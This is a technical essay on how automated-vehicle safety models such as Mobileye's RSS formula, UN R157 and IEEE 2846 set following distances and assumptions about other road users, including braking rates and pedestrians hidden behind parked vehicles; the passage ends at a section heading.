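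Real cars can brake harder than 8 m/s². In *An Open, Transparent, technology neutral Industry-driven Approach to Safety*, the Intel engineer Jack Weast estimates maximum braking for six vehicles from published stopping distances. (Intel owned Mobileye, and Weast worked on standards for both.) His estimates range from 8.19 m/s² for a 1996 Honda Civic to 12.57 m/s² for a 2018 Porsche 911 GT3. Behind the Porsche, the 42-metre gap would have to be 62 metres. With gaps that long, the lane would carry about 1,600 cars an hour instead of 2,310.

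Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues anticipate this, explaining that b_max represents an upper bound on reasonable behaviour and need not reflect a physical limit. A driver who brakes harder than that in a dangerous situation becomes responsible for the crash.

### Dangerous situations, blame time and proper response

The formula is part of a larger set of definitions that assign responsibility. Two cars are in a dangerous situation when they are too close both lengthwise and sideways. Cars side by side in neighbouring lanes have no lengthwise gap, but they are safe if the sideways gap is big enough. A second formula gives the minimum sideways gap. It assumes that both cars drift towards each other during the response time and then steer out of the drift. It also adds a small margin because no car holds a perfectly straight line.

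The blame time is the last safe moment before the danger began. From then on, each car must make its proper response, which depends on which gap had been safe until then. If it was the lengthwise gap, the rear car may accelerate at up to a for ρ seconds and must then brake at b_min or harder until it stops, while the front car must not brake harder than b_max. If it was the sideways gap, the cars must stop moving towards each other.

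A car is responsible for a crash if it departed from its proper response at any time between the blame time and the impact. Both cars can be responsible.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that if every car always responds properly, no cars collide. Two cars can collide only after entering a dangerous situation, and every dangerous situation begins at a moment when the gap is still just sufficient. The definition of a sufficient gap guarantees that the proper response, started at that moment, prevents the crash. The same argument applies to each later dangerous situation.

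When two cars approach each other in one lane, both have to brake, but the one on the wrong side of the road has to brake harder. Intel's *Parameter Discussion*, which accompanies an open-source software library for RSS, suggests 4 m/s² for the car on the wrong side and 3 m/s² for the car in its own lane. The difference comes from a judgement about fairness rather than from physics, namely that someone driving correctly should have to do less to avoid a collision than someone who isn't.

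When a driver cuts in too closely, the car behind has done nothing wrong, and a rule based purely on blame would let it carry on and hit the other car. RSS therefore adds a minimal evasive effort, which requires the blameless car to brake at a specified rate or harder after the response time. Raising that rate gives careless drivers more protection from their own mistakes but subjects the people they cut off to sharper braking. Mobileye's *Implementing the RSS Model on NHTSA Pre-Crash Scenarios* describes the braking as moderate.

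A later version of the 2017 paper widens this duty by requiring a car to brake or steer to avoid a crash whenever it can do so without creating a new danger for anyone else. R157, the UN regulation for automated lane keeping on motorways, has a very similar requirement. The later version of the paper also renames the blame time the "danger threshold time" but keeps the symbol t_b. The new name does not settle whether a court would accept the model's idea of blame.

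### Soundness against usefulness

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues judge their model by whether it is sound, meaning that it assigns responsibility as people would, and useful, meaning that it allows agile driving. Agility matters because an excessively defensive car confuses other drivers and holds up traffic. A model that never held the automated car responsible would be "useful but not sound", while one that held it responsible for every crash would never wrongly clear it, but no car could drive under such a model.

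*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* also calls for the model to be efficiently verifiable, so that engineers can check compliance without tracing every possible consequence of an action far into the future. The safe distance meets this requirement well because a computer can calculate it many times a second from two speeds and four constants.

To argue that RSS is sound, Mobileye applied it to 37 types of pre-crash situation from an NHTSA study, which together account for about 99.4% of crashes involving light vehicles. Mobileye concedes one mismatch with human judgement. If a driver pulls out at a junction and the car with the right of way could have stopped, RSS may assign blame only to the car with the right of way, although most people would also blame the driver who pulled out. Mobileye defends this as caution, because it wants RSS never to treat an automated car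 as blameless when people would blame it, and an automated car with the right of way will yield if it has to.

By that standard, soundness depends heavily on b_max. Suppose an automated car is following the Porsche at 42 metres when the Porsche's driver brakes as hard as possible for a child. The automated car makes its proper response but still hits the Porsche. With b_max at 8 m/s², the automated car is not at fault under RSS, though most people would probably say it was following too closely. Raising b_max to 12.6 m/s² would remove the mismatch, but every car would then take up another 20 metres of road.

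The conflict is less severe in practice because b_min is a minimum, and a car can brake harder. An automated car that did not accelerate, responded in half a second and braked at 8 m/s² instead of 6 would stop about 6 metres short of the Porsche. The duty to avoid a crash where possible would also require it to brake that hard. But much of the protection would then come from the car performing better than the formula requires.

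The 2017 paper does not set values for the parameters, which it says "should be determined to some reasonable values by regulation" and may differ between human and robotic drivers. Mobileye later described a different process, in which industry and standards bodies discuss the values and regulators are likely to facilitate. That would give companies a much larger role in choosing the following distance their own cars must keep.

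*Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) describes the parameters as setting a "culturally sensitive balance between safety and usefulness", which developers can tune to the place where the car will drive. Local tuning is sensible if drivers in one city leave more room than drivers in another, but it is harder to defend if people in the second city simply accept more crashes.

Intel's library starts with a response time of 1 second for the automated car and 2 seconds for all others, and sets a at 3.5 m/s², b_min at 4 m/s² and b_max at 8 m/s². It treats every other car as human-driven because the software may not be able to detect which ones are automated. At 108 km/h, these values produce a gap of about 116 metres, more than twice the German rule of thumb. Intel calls them suggestions and acknowledges that they may need adjusting to allow reasonable driving.

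Much of the excess comes from assuming that the rear car is accelerating. At 50 km/h, with a 2-second response time, an assumed acceleration of 4 m/s² increases the gap from roughly 40 to 80 metres. When a car is cruising behind another, its software usually isn't planning to speed up, so Intel considered leaving out the acceleration term in that case. It kept the term because the software would otherwise have to account for every unintended acceleration, such as a car rolling downhill, and because, if the formula became a regulation, the distance would apply whatever the software planned.

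Intel based the sideways gap on the width of the lane. A 2-metre car in the middle of a 3-metre lane has half a metre to spare on each side. If the formula requires more than that, two cars can't pass each other in neighbouring lanes. If the accelerations for drifting and correcting were equal, the limit would be below 0.1 m/s², and a lane change would take almost 8 seconds. Intel therefore chose 0.2 m/s² for the drift and 0.8 m/s² for the correction, which lets traffic keep moving. Choosing these values did not require measuring how sharply drivers actually swerve.

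### The time gaps in R157

The United Nations took a simpler approach in R157. At speeds up to 60 km/h, the system must keep a minimum time gap from the vehicle ahead:

| Speed | Cars and vans | Buses and heavier lorries |
|---|---|---|
| 7.2 km/h | 1.0 s (2.0 m) | 1.2 s (2.4 m) |
| 20 km/h | 1.2 s (6.7 m) | 1.6 s (8.9 m) |
| 40 km/h | 1.4 s (15.6 m) | 2.0 s (22.2 m) |
| 60 km/h | 1.6 s (26.7 m) | 2.4 s (40.0 m) |

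The table contains no response time or braking rate, but a little algebra yields values that would produce it. From 10 km/h upwards, the distances for cars fit d = v + 0.036v², with v in metres per second. If both cars have the same speed and the rear one is not accelerating, the RSS formula has the same shape:

d = vρ + v² × (1/(2b_min) − 1/(2b_max))

A response time of 1 second, a b_max of 8 m/s² and a b_min of about 5.1 m/s² reproduce the table for cars. For heavy vehicles, a response time of 1.2 seconds and a b_min of about 3.7 m/s² reproduce it. Other combinations fit equally well, such as a b_max of 10 m/s² and a b_min of 5.8 m/s² for cars. A driver or an inspector can check a time gap more easily than an RSS distance. But someone who thinks 1.6 seconds is too short can't tell from the table which assumption to dispute.

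The table ends at 60 km/h. Above that speed, the system must follow the minimum distances of the country it is driving in, so national rules set the gap for most ordinary motorway driving. Continuing the table's pattern to 108 km/h would give about 62 metres, close to the 60 metres given by the two-second rule and the 54 metres given by the German rule.

R157 is stricter than RSS about the car in front. The system must avoid hitting a leading vehicle that brakes as hard as it can, unless that vehicle has just cut in and shortened the gap. R157 doesn't excuse a collision because the leading vehicle braked harder than some reasonable maximum, so the manufacturer has to allow for cars like the Porsche. At 60 km/h this is easy. With the minimum gap and a half-second response, a car behind the Porsche needs to brake at only about 4.7 m/s². At 108 km/h and the German gap of 54 metres, it needs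 about 6 m/s². A modern car can easily do that on a dry road but not on a slippery one.

R157 and RSS also differ on what happens when the gap becomes too short. Under R157, the system should restore the gap at the next opportunity, without braking harshly except in an emergency, because harsh braking can spread backwards through traffic. Under RSS, the car has to brake at b_min or harder once the response time is over. Mobileye's web page *responsibility sensitive safety* says the car brakes as soon as the gap is less than the minimum and continues until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. To be comfortable, an RSS car would therefore have to keep more than the minimum distance.

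According to the same page, a Chinese industry alliance has approved the standard that was still pending in 2019. The standard uses RSS to define minimum safe distance, dangerous situations and proper response. The page also lists IEEE 2846, a then-forthcoming standard on assumptions about other road users.

### Fitting the formula to recorded traffic

Researchers can look for the values that best match how people drive, rather than debate each one. *RSS Model Calibration and Evaluation for AV Driving Safety* (Huang, Elli and colleagues, 2021) presents a method for this that doesn't need many crashes or near-crashes, which are rare in recordings. *AV Safety Metrics* (Elli, 2021) describes applying the method to three hours of drone footage of more than 30,000 vehicles at two Los Angeles freeway sites.

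The researchers separated ordinary car-following from safety-critical events, in which a vehicle braked at 4 m/s² or harder. Only 0.15% of cases were critical. An optimisation program then searched for the parameters that brought the RSS distance as close as possible to the gaps in ordinary following. The RSS distance also had to be at least as long as the gaps in the critical events, so that the formula would separate the two groups.

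The best fit had a response time of 1.92 seconds. A longer response time and weaker braking both lengthen the gap and can partly substitute for each other in the fit, so this figure does not directly measure how quickly Californians react. Elli then replaced 1.92 seconds with an assumed 0.5 seconds for an automated car. At 30 m/s, that change alone shortens the distance by at least 43 metres.

Elli suggests that governments could use the method to set the level of risk they want. But a formula fitted to existing traffic has the same weakness as a speed limit set at the 85th percentile of measured speeds. If drivers follow too closely, their short gaps become the formula's baseline. Replacing the human response time with a machine's then shortens those gaps further, although a regulator might have preferred to use the faster response to make driving safer.

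*Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) instead fits the RSS distance to a rule of thumb, which sets the gap in metres at half the speed in km/h. To study drone recordings of German motorways, the researchers set ρ to 0.6 seconds, a to 5 m/s² and b_max to 8 m/s², and chose a b_min of 6 m/s² to roughly match the rule. At 108 km/h, the formula gives about 53 metres and the rule gives 54. Because the researchers chose b_min to produce this match, the formula explains the rule mechanically but provides no independent evidence that it is safe.

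Many human drivers don't follow such rules. *Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior* (2022) scored more than 14 million data points from Waymo's public driving recordings against a safety-distance rule based on traffic law, not on RSS. Slightly more than half of the drivers followed it strictly. Almost 80% scored at least 0.75 on a scale where 1 means full compliance, so most violations were small, and errors in the recordings account for some of the large ones. Violations would be far more common with the 111-metre version of RSS, because even a driver who stayed two seconds behind the car ahead would break it constantly.

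Studies of RSS in simulated traffic have repeatedly found it too cautious. Chai, Zeng and colleagues (2020) note that its long following distances reduce traffic efficiency, whereas Mobileye's *Vision Zero* (2019) presents RSS as a way to eliminate crashes without reducing traffic flow. These views conflict less than they seem to, because the same formula can allow 930 or 3,850 cars an hour, depending on the parameter values.

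*Efficiency performance and safety evaluation of the responsibility-sensitive safety* (Hassanin, Wang and colleagues, 2022) tested a less cautious version of the formula on 6,146 episodes of freeway driving in Shanghai, 223 of them near-crashes. The modified formula replaces the maximum acceleration with the car's actual acceleration a moment earlier, counting only positive acceleration, and adds a small gap for stationary cars. This change is close to the shortcut Intel rejected. Simulated cars using the modified formula drove faster, more smoothly and closer together than cars using the original.

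They also did better than the human drivers in the near-crashes. RSS reduced the severity of at least 80% of these events. For most of them, the average minimum time to collision (the gap divided by the closing speed) rose from 1.65 to 4.08 seconds with one driving controller and from 1.53 to 3.44 seconds with the other. These results are good evidence that the full worst-case acceleration is unnecessary in much freeway traffic. They don't address Intel's worry about a car that speeds up unexpectedly. The change also made acceleration somewhat unstable, which the researchers had to correct in the controllers.

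More recent work relies even less on fixed values. *SafeCast* (2025), a model that predicts how nearby traffic will move, estimates acceleration and braking limits from the recent paths of surrounding vehicles. These limits may suit each road better than a single national number. But a regulator could no longer look up the value of b_max and object to it, because it would depend on who was driving nearby.

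### Sensor error, slopes and road grip

The formula treats speeds, distances and braking rates as known, but a car on a real road has to estimate them. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019) give the most detailed account of the difficulties in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*. They worked on a joint project to validate and improve RSS, with funding from Intel, so this criticism came partly from the model's sponsors.

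Small errors matter at motorway speeds. In the 42-metre example, if the sensors measure the front car's speed as 30 m/s when it is 29, the correct gap is nearly 4 metres longer. On a 6% downhill slope, gravity reduces both cars' braking by about 0.6 m/s², and the gap rises to about 46 metres. If instead a wet surface halves both cars' braking, the gap rises to about 68 metres. On a bend, the tyres use some of their grip to turn the car, which leaves less for braking.

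The two cars may have different grip. Koopman and colleagues describe a front car braking on a cleared strip of snowy road while the car behind, slightly to one side, slides on ice. They calculated safe distances for different combinations of braking ability, with both cars travelling at 25 m/s (90 km/h) and a half-second response time. The safe distance is about 40 metres when both cars can brake well on an ordinary road, but 727 metres when the rear car is on ice and the front car has excellent grip. Always keeping the longer distance would make a car impractical on dry roads.

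They also found a case that the original derivation misses. If the rear car has better brakes than the front car, the two can collide while both are still moving, even though the rear car's calculated stopping point is behind the front car's. Suppose a car that can brake at 8 m/s² is following a lorry that can brake at only 4, both travelling at 30 m/s, with a half-second response and a at 3 m/s². The original formula gives a minimum distance of zero, but the car needs about 2.4 metres to avoid touching the lorry partway through the stop. Koopman and colleagues supply an extra equation to cover this. The mistake is easy to repair and affects only following distances shorter than any sensible driver would leave, but it shows that a proof applies only under its assumptions, and the 2017 proof explicitly assumes that the rear car brakes less hard.

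Other researchers have checked the mathematics by computer. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) reports formal proofs that the RSS safety conditions are optimal, meaning that no shorter distance would guarantee safety under the same assumptions. Shortening the distance therefore requires changing an assumption or allowing another way to avoid a collision. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) discusses an extension that lets the rear car swerve as well as brake, which considerably reduces the distance it needs if there is room to swerve.

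Qi (2024), in *Dilemma of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety in Longitudinal Mixed Autonomous Vehicles Flow*, argues that RSS alone cannot guarantee safety when automated cars share the road with human drivers. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues would largely agree. Their proof that nobody collides requires everyone to respond properly, and they give the example of a car boxed in on all sides that can do nothing if a neighbour steers into it. They promise only that the automated car won't cause a crash.

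"On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars" deals with sensor errors outside the formula, by using independent sensing systems that can each detect an object and by setting a target of one fatal error per billion hours. To account for road grip, it allows different parameters on wet, icy and snowy roads. Koopman and colleagues accept changing the parameters but point out that a car has to know which conditions it is in, and that filtering cannot rule out a run of bad sensor readings.

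One proposal divides a vehicle's operational design domain, the conditions in which its developer intends it to drive, into many small regions. One region might be dry, flat motorway at 54 to 56 mph, and another a steep hill with patches of ice. In each region, the car uses the worst braking values for that region alone, so engineers can still prove that its following distance is safe. The uncertainty is then in which region applies, which the car decides by estimating probabilities. For example, it might switch to the icy settings before a bridge in near-freezing weather, even if it hasn't seen any ice.

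They apply the same idea to a row of parked cars. They write that treating every parked car as if it hid a child would produce "gridlock 24 hours a day". A passing car could instead drive at an ordinary speed in the middle of the night, slow down when children are nearby, and slow to a crawl when a ball rolls into the street. Somebody still has to decide how likely a child must be before the car slows down, and the proof of safety assumes that decision has already been made.

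## Assumptions about what other road users will do

The distance given by the following-distance formula prevents a crash only if the car in front brakes no harder than b_max. Any calculation of safe driving has to assume limits like this on other people's behaviour, because a car that prepared for everything they might do could not move. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give the example of a driver pulling out where a building hides the road to one side. However carefully the driver edges forward, a car behind the building could be coming fast enough to make pulling out dangerous. If the driver assumes a top speed for the hidden car, they can find a safe way to approach the junction.

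Standards and regulations usually require an automated driving system to be ready for any reasonably foreseeable behaviour by other road users. People who behave in less foreseeable ways bear much of the risk themselves, whether or not they could help it. Requiring systems to be ready for more kinds of behaviour protects these people but slows everyone else down.

### IEEE 2846, a list of assumptions without values

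IEEE (2022) published a standard on these assumptions, IEEE 2846-2022, in April 2022. It defines reasonably foreseeable behaviour as "technically possible and with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence". For a set of common driving situations, it then lists the quantities about which a developer must assume something. A slide overview by IEEE (2022) presents seven situations:

| Situation | Examples of what the developer must assume about others |
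|---|---|
| Driving behind someone | The hardest they will brake |
| Driving beside someone | How fast they may move sideways, and their longest response time |
| Driving between two road users | How hard the one behind may accelerate, and the least it will brake |
| Someone crossing on foot or by bicycle | Their top speed, and how quickly they may change direction |
| Meeting oncoming traffic | How hard it may accelerate, and how far it may drift within its lane |
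| Crossing a junction in clear view | How hard others will brake, and how quickly they may turn |
| Crossing a junction with hidden road users | How hard someone out of sight may accelerate, forwards or sideways |

The standard leaves all the values to developers. For example, it requires them to assume a maximum braking rate for the car in front, but gives that rate as a symbol with no number. One company could choose 6 m/s² and another 10 m/s², and both would follow the standard if each can argue that its figure is reasonably foreseeable.

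There is a reasonable case for leaving the numbers out. In *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach*, Weast points out that what counts as a safe distance may differ between Germany and Italy. A committee that insisted on one figure for both countries might never have finished. The list is useful even without values, because a developer who has never considered how quickly a cyclist might swerve now has to, and an assessor can ask to see the answer.

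IEEE's overview presents IEEE 2846 as the only standard with a "framework for acceptable risk", but the standard doesn't give the numbers that determine how much risk is acceptable. The overview also says that the standard's verification methods don't set pass/fail criteria for particular scenarios. The working group's home page, IEEE's *WG*, makes a more limited claim. It says that the standard doesn't cover errors in perception and prediction and doesn't guarantee the safety of the whole system.

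Governments have occasionally set a value for how hard other vehicles might brake. The overview cites a German rule under which an automated vehicle may assume that vehicles ahead brake at no more than 10 m/s². For a quick-reacting car at 108 km/h, Mobileye's formula gave a gap of 42 metres when the vehicle ahead was assumed to brake at up to 8 m/s², the value used earlier, and would give 53 metres with the German figure.

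Guidance on choosing values came later, in IEEE 3321-2024, published in April 2025 (IEEE, 2025). It is a recommended practice, so it offers advice rather than the requirements a standard would set. It covers how to identify values for a given situation, update them as the situation develops, and check them against the performance the developer wants from the whole model. Updating matters because a pedestrian who has looked at the car and stopped calls for different assumptions from one who is running with their back to it.

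An amendment, IEEE 2846a-2025, adds lane changes and more types of road user. IEEE's project description also mentions merging lanes and guidelines for building complex scenarios from simple ones. In May 2026 the amendment was on sale as an approved draft, and the formal version was due that summer.

The group's voting members are companies. IEEE's *May 2026 Status Report* (2026) names eight active ones: Aurora, Denso, Foretellix, Nvidia, Qualcomm, Uber, Waymo and Zoox. They develop automated vehicles, supply parts and software for them, or sell rides. Regulators such as the US Department of Transportation occasionally attend as observers. Weast chaired the group until 2022, when, according to IEEE's *June 2022 Status Report* (2022), Waymo's Francesca Favarò took over as acting chair. The members know the most about the subject, and a list of physical quantities gives them little room to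 favour themselves. They would have had far more room if they had also chosen the values, so leaving the values blank may be better until someone with a broader mandate sets them.

### How rare is too rare to plan for?

In *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable*, de Gelder and Op den Camp (2023) estimate how hard the car in front might brake. They first choose a frequency, such as once in 10 hours of driving, and treat anything rarer as unforeseeable. They then look for the deceleration that drivers exceed exactly that often.

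Their data came from 20 experienced drivers who each drove a 50 km route six times in a car with radar and a camera, 63 hours in all. The vehicle ahead slowed down 1,300 times, or about 20.6 times an hour. A threshold of once in 10 hours therefore excludes the hardest one in 206 of these events. The researchers fitted a curve to the hardest tenth and read off the limit:

| Threshold | Limit from the hardest tenth of events | Limit from a curve fitted to all events |
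|---|---|---|
| Once in 10 hours | 2.34 m/s² | 3.01 m/s² |
| Once in 100 hours | 3.36 m/s² | 5.41 m/s² |

(These are averages over a whole slowdown. With the smooth braking profile the researchers assume, the peak is more than half as high again.)

The choices of threshold and curve both change the limit considerably. The two columns aren't strictly comparable because the second also allows for the vehicle's speed, but a developer could defend any limit from 2.34 to 5.41 with the same 63 hours of driving. The lower row is less reliable because the recordings are shorter than the 100 hours it describes, so it depends on the shape of the fitted curve beyond most of the data.

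An event that occurs once in 100 hours of driving seems rare to someone who drives an hour a day, but a fleet of 3,000 cars, each driving ten hours a day, would meet it about 300 times a day. Most of these events would not end in a crash, since a car can usually brake harder than planned. But IEEE's definition refers to a "measurable" rate, and a company with a large fleet can measure the rate of very strange behaviour. Taken literally, the definition requires a company to plan for more kinds of unusual behaviour as its fleet grows. That seems right, since the company is also exposing more people to its cars.

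Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal (2023), in *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data*, followed the IEEE method more directly. They took the most extreme value they observed as the limit of foreseeable behaviour. Their data came from almost three hours of drone footage of a university campus in Aachen, Germany, with 1,124 vehicles and 7,101 pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. In 1,464 cases of pedestrians crossing in front of a car away from a crosswalk, the fastest pedestrian reached 8.24 m/s, or about 30 km/h. The hardest braking by a vehicle with a car behind it was only 2.01 m/s².

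Using the maximum observed value is simple, but that value depends on how long the recording lasts. On this campus, the maximum pedestrian speed came from someone sprinting, while the maximum braking came from data with no emergency stops. A car designed around both values would be very cautious near pedestrians but badly unprepared for a driver who braked hard to avoid one.

Published studies don't give a single value for pedestrian speed either. The figures in IEEE's overview range from an average of 1.5 m/s at a crosswalk to a maximum of 12.4 m/s, which is about Usain Bolt's top speed in the 100 metres.

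### Planning for drivers who speed

Unlike IEEE 2846, R157 puts the numbers in the law. When the United Nations added lane changes to the regulation in 2023, it had to account for a vehicle approaching fast in the next lane from beyond the sensors' range. The system must assume that such a vehicle is just beyond its rearward detection range, travelling at the speed limit plus 30 km/h or at 160 km/h, whichever is lower.

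The system may then make an ordinary lane change only if this imaginary driver could cope with it. The driver must not have to brake harder than 3 m/s², starting 0.4 seconds into the manoeuvre, to stay at least as far back as the automated car travels in one second. If the automated car is going at v and the other at u, the distance it needs to see behind it is:

s = 0.4(u − v) + (u − v)²/(2 × 3) + v

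When a car moves out at 100 km/h on a motorway with a 130 km/h limit, the regulation assumes other traffic is travelling at 160 km/h, which makes the required distance s about 81 metres. If everyone were assumed to obey the limit, it would be 43 metres. Because the regulation allows for speeding, manufacturers have to fit sensors with almost twice the range, and passengers may wait longer behind a lorry.

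R157's allowance for speeding drivers is sensible, because speeding is common on motorways and endangers other people as well as the speeding driver. It also separates foreseeability from blame, since it gives room to a driver who is plainly in the wrong. Under RSS, by contrast, a driver who brakes harder than b_max is responsible for what follows.

The cap at 160 km/h is harder to justify. On stretches of German autobahn without a limit, a driver may legally be doing 200 km/h. If an automated car with 81 metres of rearward vision pulled out at 100 km/h just before that driver came into range, the driver would have to brake at about 5.5 m/s² to avoid hitting it, which is above R157's own threshold for an emergency manoeuvre. The cap therefore covers moderate speeding but not all legal driving.

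R157 also accounts for people driving on the hard shoulder. If the automated car has to pull over there because its driver has not responded or something has failed, it must assume that an unseen vehicle is approaching at 80 km/h or at 40 km/h above its own speed, whichever is lower.

The assumption about pedestrians is less generous. When the car is travelling at up to 60 km/h, the system must avoid hitting an unobstructed pedestrian who crosses at up to 5 km/h. When the car is going faster, the system only has to use strategies that reduce the chance of a collision. A person crossing a motorway has probably left a broken-down car and is likely to run, which is faster than the assumed 5 km/h.

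### The child behind the van

On the residential street, the developer needs a speed for passing the parked van. Suppose a child may step out 15 metres ahead. The car's stopping distance is vt + v²/(2a), where v is its speed, t is its response time and a is its braking deceleration. A car that responds in half a second and brakes at 6 m/s² can stop within 15 metres from a speed of up to about 39 km/h, but the limit falls to about 28 km/h if it responds in one second and brakes at 4 m/s².

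The 15 metres is an assumption. As the car approaches the van, the child could step out only 10 metres ahead, which lowers the quicker car's permitted speed to 30 km/h, or 5 metres ahead, which lowers it to 19 km/h.

The child's speed limits how far the car has to slow, because the child needs time to reach the car's path. Call that time T. If the child appears far enough ahead, the car can stop. If the child appears very close, the car can keep going, and its front will be past before the child arrives. The dangerous distances lie in between, where the car is too close to stop and too far away to get past. They disappear if the stopping distance is no longer than the distance the car covers in T:

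vt + v²/(2a) ≤ vT, so v ≤ 2a(T − t)

For the quicker car, the highest speeds that satisfy this are:

| Clear space between the van and the car's path | Child walking at 5 km/h | Child running at 10 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 10 km/h | No speed is low enough |
| 2 m | 41 km/h | 10 km/h |
| 3 m | 72 km/h | 25 km/h |

With 3 metres of space and a 50 km/h limit, a developer who assumes that children walk doesn't need to slow the car, but one who assumes that they run has to halve its speed. With 1 metre, even the developer who assumes walking has to slow the car to 10 km/h. Passing 300 metres of closely parked cars would then take 108 seconds, compared with 36 seconds at 30 km/h. Where the road allows it, moving the car over by a metre helps more than any plausible improvement in the brakes. If the developer instead used the 8.24 m/s from Aachen, the car would need more than 4 metres of space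 to pass at all.

The formula is still lenient in one respect, because it counts a child running into the side of the car as a success. Graubohm, Salem and colleagues (2023), in *On Assumptions with Respect to Occlusions in Urban Environments*, also limit their more detailed model to frontal collisions, and note that the car's speed and shape affect how badly someone can be hurt by hitting its side. Their simulations are consistent with the table. Even without worst-case assumptions, a car has to drive far more slowly than people do to always avoid the child.

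Graubohm and colleagues also find a tension in the RSS documents, which describe slowing for a possible person behind every obstruction as "too defensive". Yet RSS clears the car of responsibility for hitting a pedestrian who emerges from a hidden spot only if the car doesn't accelerate once the pedestrian is visible and its average speed from then until the impact is lower than the pedestrian's. They calculate that meeting these conditions could require driving at less than 10 km/h before anyone appears.

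Official tests mostly simulate a walking child. Euro NCAP, which rates new cars for safety, sends a child-sized dummy out from behind a parked vehicle at 5 km/h, and the European Union's 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles use the same speed in their pedestrian tests. Young children can run at twice that speed. The tests also begin with the car already at a set speed, so they measure how well it brakes but show little about whether it should have slowed down beforehand.

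The EU rules separately require a car to slow by at least 20 km/h before it hits a pedestrian who emerges from a hidden place. Graubohm and colleagues think this is physically impossible in some cases, since the pedestrian may appear arbitrarily close to the car. The measure is also odd, because a car that slows from 50 to 30 km/h before striking a child meets the requirement, while a car that was already being careful and slows from 25 to 8 km/h does not.

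In the Santa Monica crash, the Waymo car was travelling at about 17 mph (27 km/h) when the child ran out. Education Week (2026) quotes Waymo as saying its technology detected the child "as soon as they began to emerge". If that is right, better sensors would not have helped. With a half-second response and braking at 6 m/s², a car at that speed needs 8.6 metres to stop, and it would need about 3 metres of clear space to satisfy the formula for a child running at 10 km/h.

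### Whose behaviour counts as foreseeable

Under the principle of trust in German traffic law, drivers may generally trust other people to follow the rules, so they needn't expect an adult on the pavement to dash into the road. As Graubohm and colleagues explain, the principle doesn't extend to children, or to adults who show clear signs of impaired judgement. It works when the driver can see who is there. If a developer applies it to someone hidden behind a van, they are assuming that the person is an adult with sound judgement.

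Rarity is a poor reason for excluding children. They are a small share of the people on most streets at most hours, and a university campus on a weekday probably has hardly any. A limit based on how often something happens tends to leave out what only a few people do, even when they do it regularly and can't be expected to stop. Parents also keep children away from fast roads, so recordings of such a road will show few children running out, and a developer could use those recordings to justify keeping the traffic fast.

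Assumptions about road users may also fail for disabled people. The IEEE method selects quantities that could bring someone closer to the car, so for a person crossing the road, Certad and colleagues list maximum speeds and accelerations but no minimum walking speed. Someone who crosses slowly is usually in plain view, and the car can wait, but the omission matters if the software plans to pass behind a person on the assumption that they will have cleared the lane. Response time is a more serious problem because a blind person may not know that a quiet electric car is there, in which case no assumed response time is long enough.

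Driving habits also vary between countries, and using recordings of local drivers to predict what others will do can make a car more careful. If drivers in one city often cut in sharply, sharp cut-ins are foreseeable there and the car must leave room for them. A car calibrated in a calmer city would be unprepared for these drivers, and it would also be unprepared for a visitor who drove like them at home. Using the same recordings to set a following distance has the opposite effect, because the car then copies local drivers, and their bad habits shorten the gap it leaves.

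Graubohm and colleagues conclude that developers lack the competence to settle these assumptions on their own and call for a broad public consensus. Few members of the public have a view on maximum lateral acceleration, but most could say whether a car on their street should be programmed to assume that a child will run, especially if they knew that this would mean passing a row of parked cars at 10 km/h.

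## The reference driver and the crashes a vehicle must avoid

R157 forbids an automated lane keeping system from causing any collision that is "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". Drivers on motorways often cut in without leaving enough room, so a crash with one of them is foreseeable. Whether it is preventable depends on who is driving the car behind, because an alert driver avoids some crashes that a tired one does not. Nobody can do much to avoid a crash if another car swerves across two metres ahead.

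Under the regulation, an automated system should avoid any crash that a competent and careful human driver could prevent. Engineers put a simulated version of this driver, called a reference driver model, in a simulated traffic situation. A crash counts as preventable if the model avoids it and unpreventable if it doesn't.

Crash statistics would test safety more directly, but they take too long to collect. *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* (Mattas, Albano and colleagues, 2022) cites a rate for human drivers of one fatal crash in 3.4 million hours, or about 380 years of nonstop driving. A simulation can classify a particular situation before the manufacturer sells any cars.

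As *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025) points out, the word "preventable" implies that some risk will remain. But manufacturers may not simply let crashes happen because they count as unpreventable. R157 also requires the system to avoid any collision it can safely avoid without causing another, and its drafters expected automated systems to prevent some crashes that a human could not. This wider duty has no threshold, so an approval authority will find it much harder to test whether a system meets it than to compare the system with a simulated driver.

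### The cut-in rule

For a slower vehicle cutting in, arguably the riskiest situation these systems face, R157 has a binding formula. The system must avoid a crash if:

TTC > v_rel ÷ (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

TTC is the time to collision, and v_rel is the closing speed. The rule applies the formula when the other vehicle's front tyre is 0.3 metres over the lane marking. It does so only if the other vehicle holds its speed and its sideways movement was visible for at least 0.72 seconds beforehand.

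The formula describes a car that takes 0.35 seconds to respond and then brakes at 6 m/s². The car closes the gap by 0.35 × v_rel metres while responding and by another v_rel²/12 metres while braking. Dividing the total by v_rel gives the time in the formula.

| Closing speed | TTC above which the system must avoid the crash | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s (18 km/h) | 0.77 s | 4 m |
| 10 m/s (36 km/h) | 1.18 s | 12 m |
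| 20 m/s (72 km/h) | 2.02 s | 40 m |
| 30 m/s (108 km/h) | 2.85 s | 86 m |

Both parameters determine which crashes the manufacturer has to prevent. If the rule assumed braking at 8 m/s² instead of 6, the shortest gap at which the system must avoid a crash would fall from 40 to 32 metres at a closing speed of 20 m/s, and the system would also have to handle cut-ins between those distances. Weast estimates that even a 1996 Honda Civic can brake that hard on a dry road. The lower figure leaves a margin for wet roads, but it also means the manufacturer doesn't have to prevent some dry-weather crashes that the brakes could have prevented.

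The visibility condition excludes the sharpest swerves. A car 1.8 metres wide in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane has to move about 1.15 metres sideways before its tyre is 0.3 metres over the line. If it averages more than 1.6 m/s sideways, it gets there in less than 0.72 seconds, so the formula does not apply and only the general duties protect the people in the two cars.

### The first model, a driver who waits for an emergency

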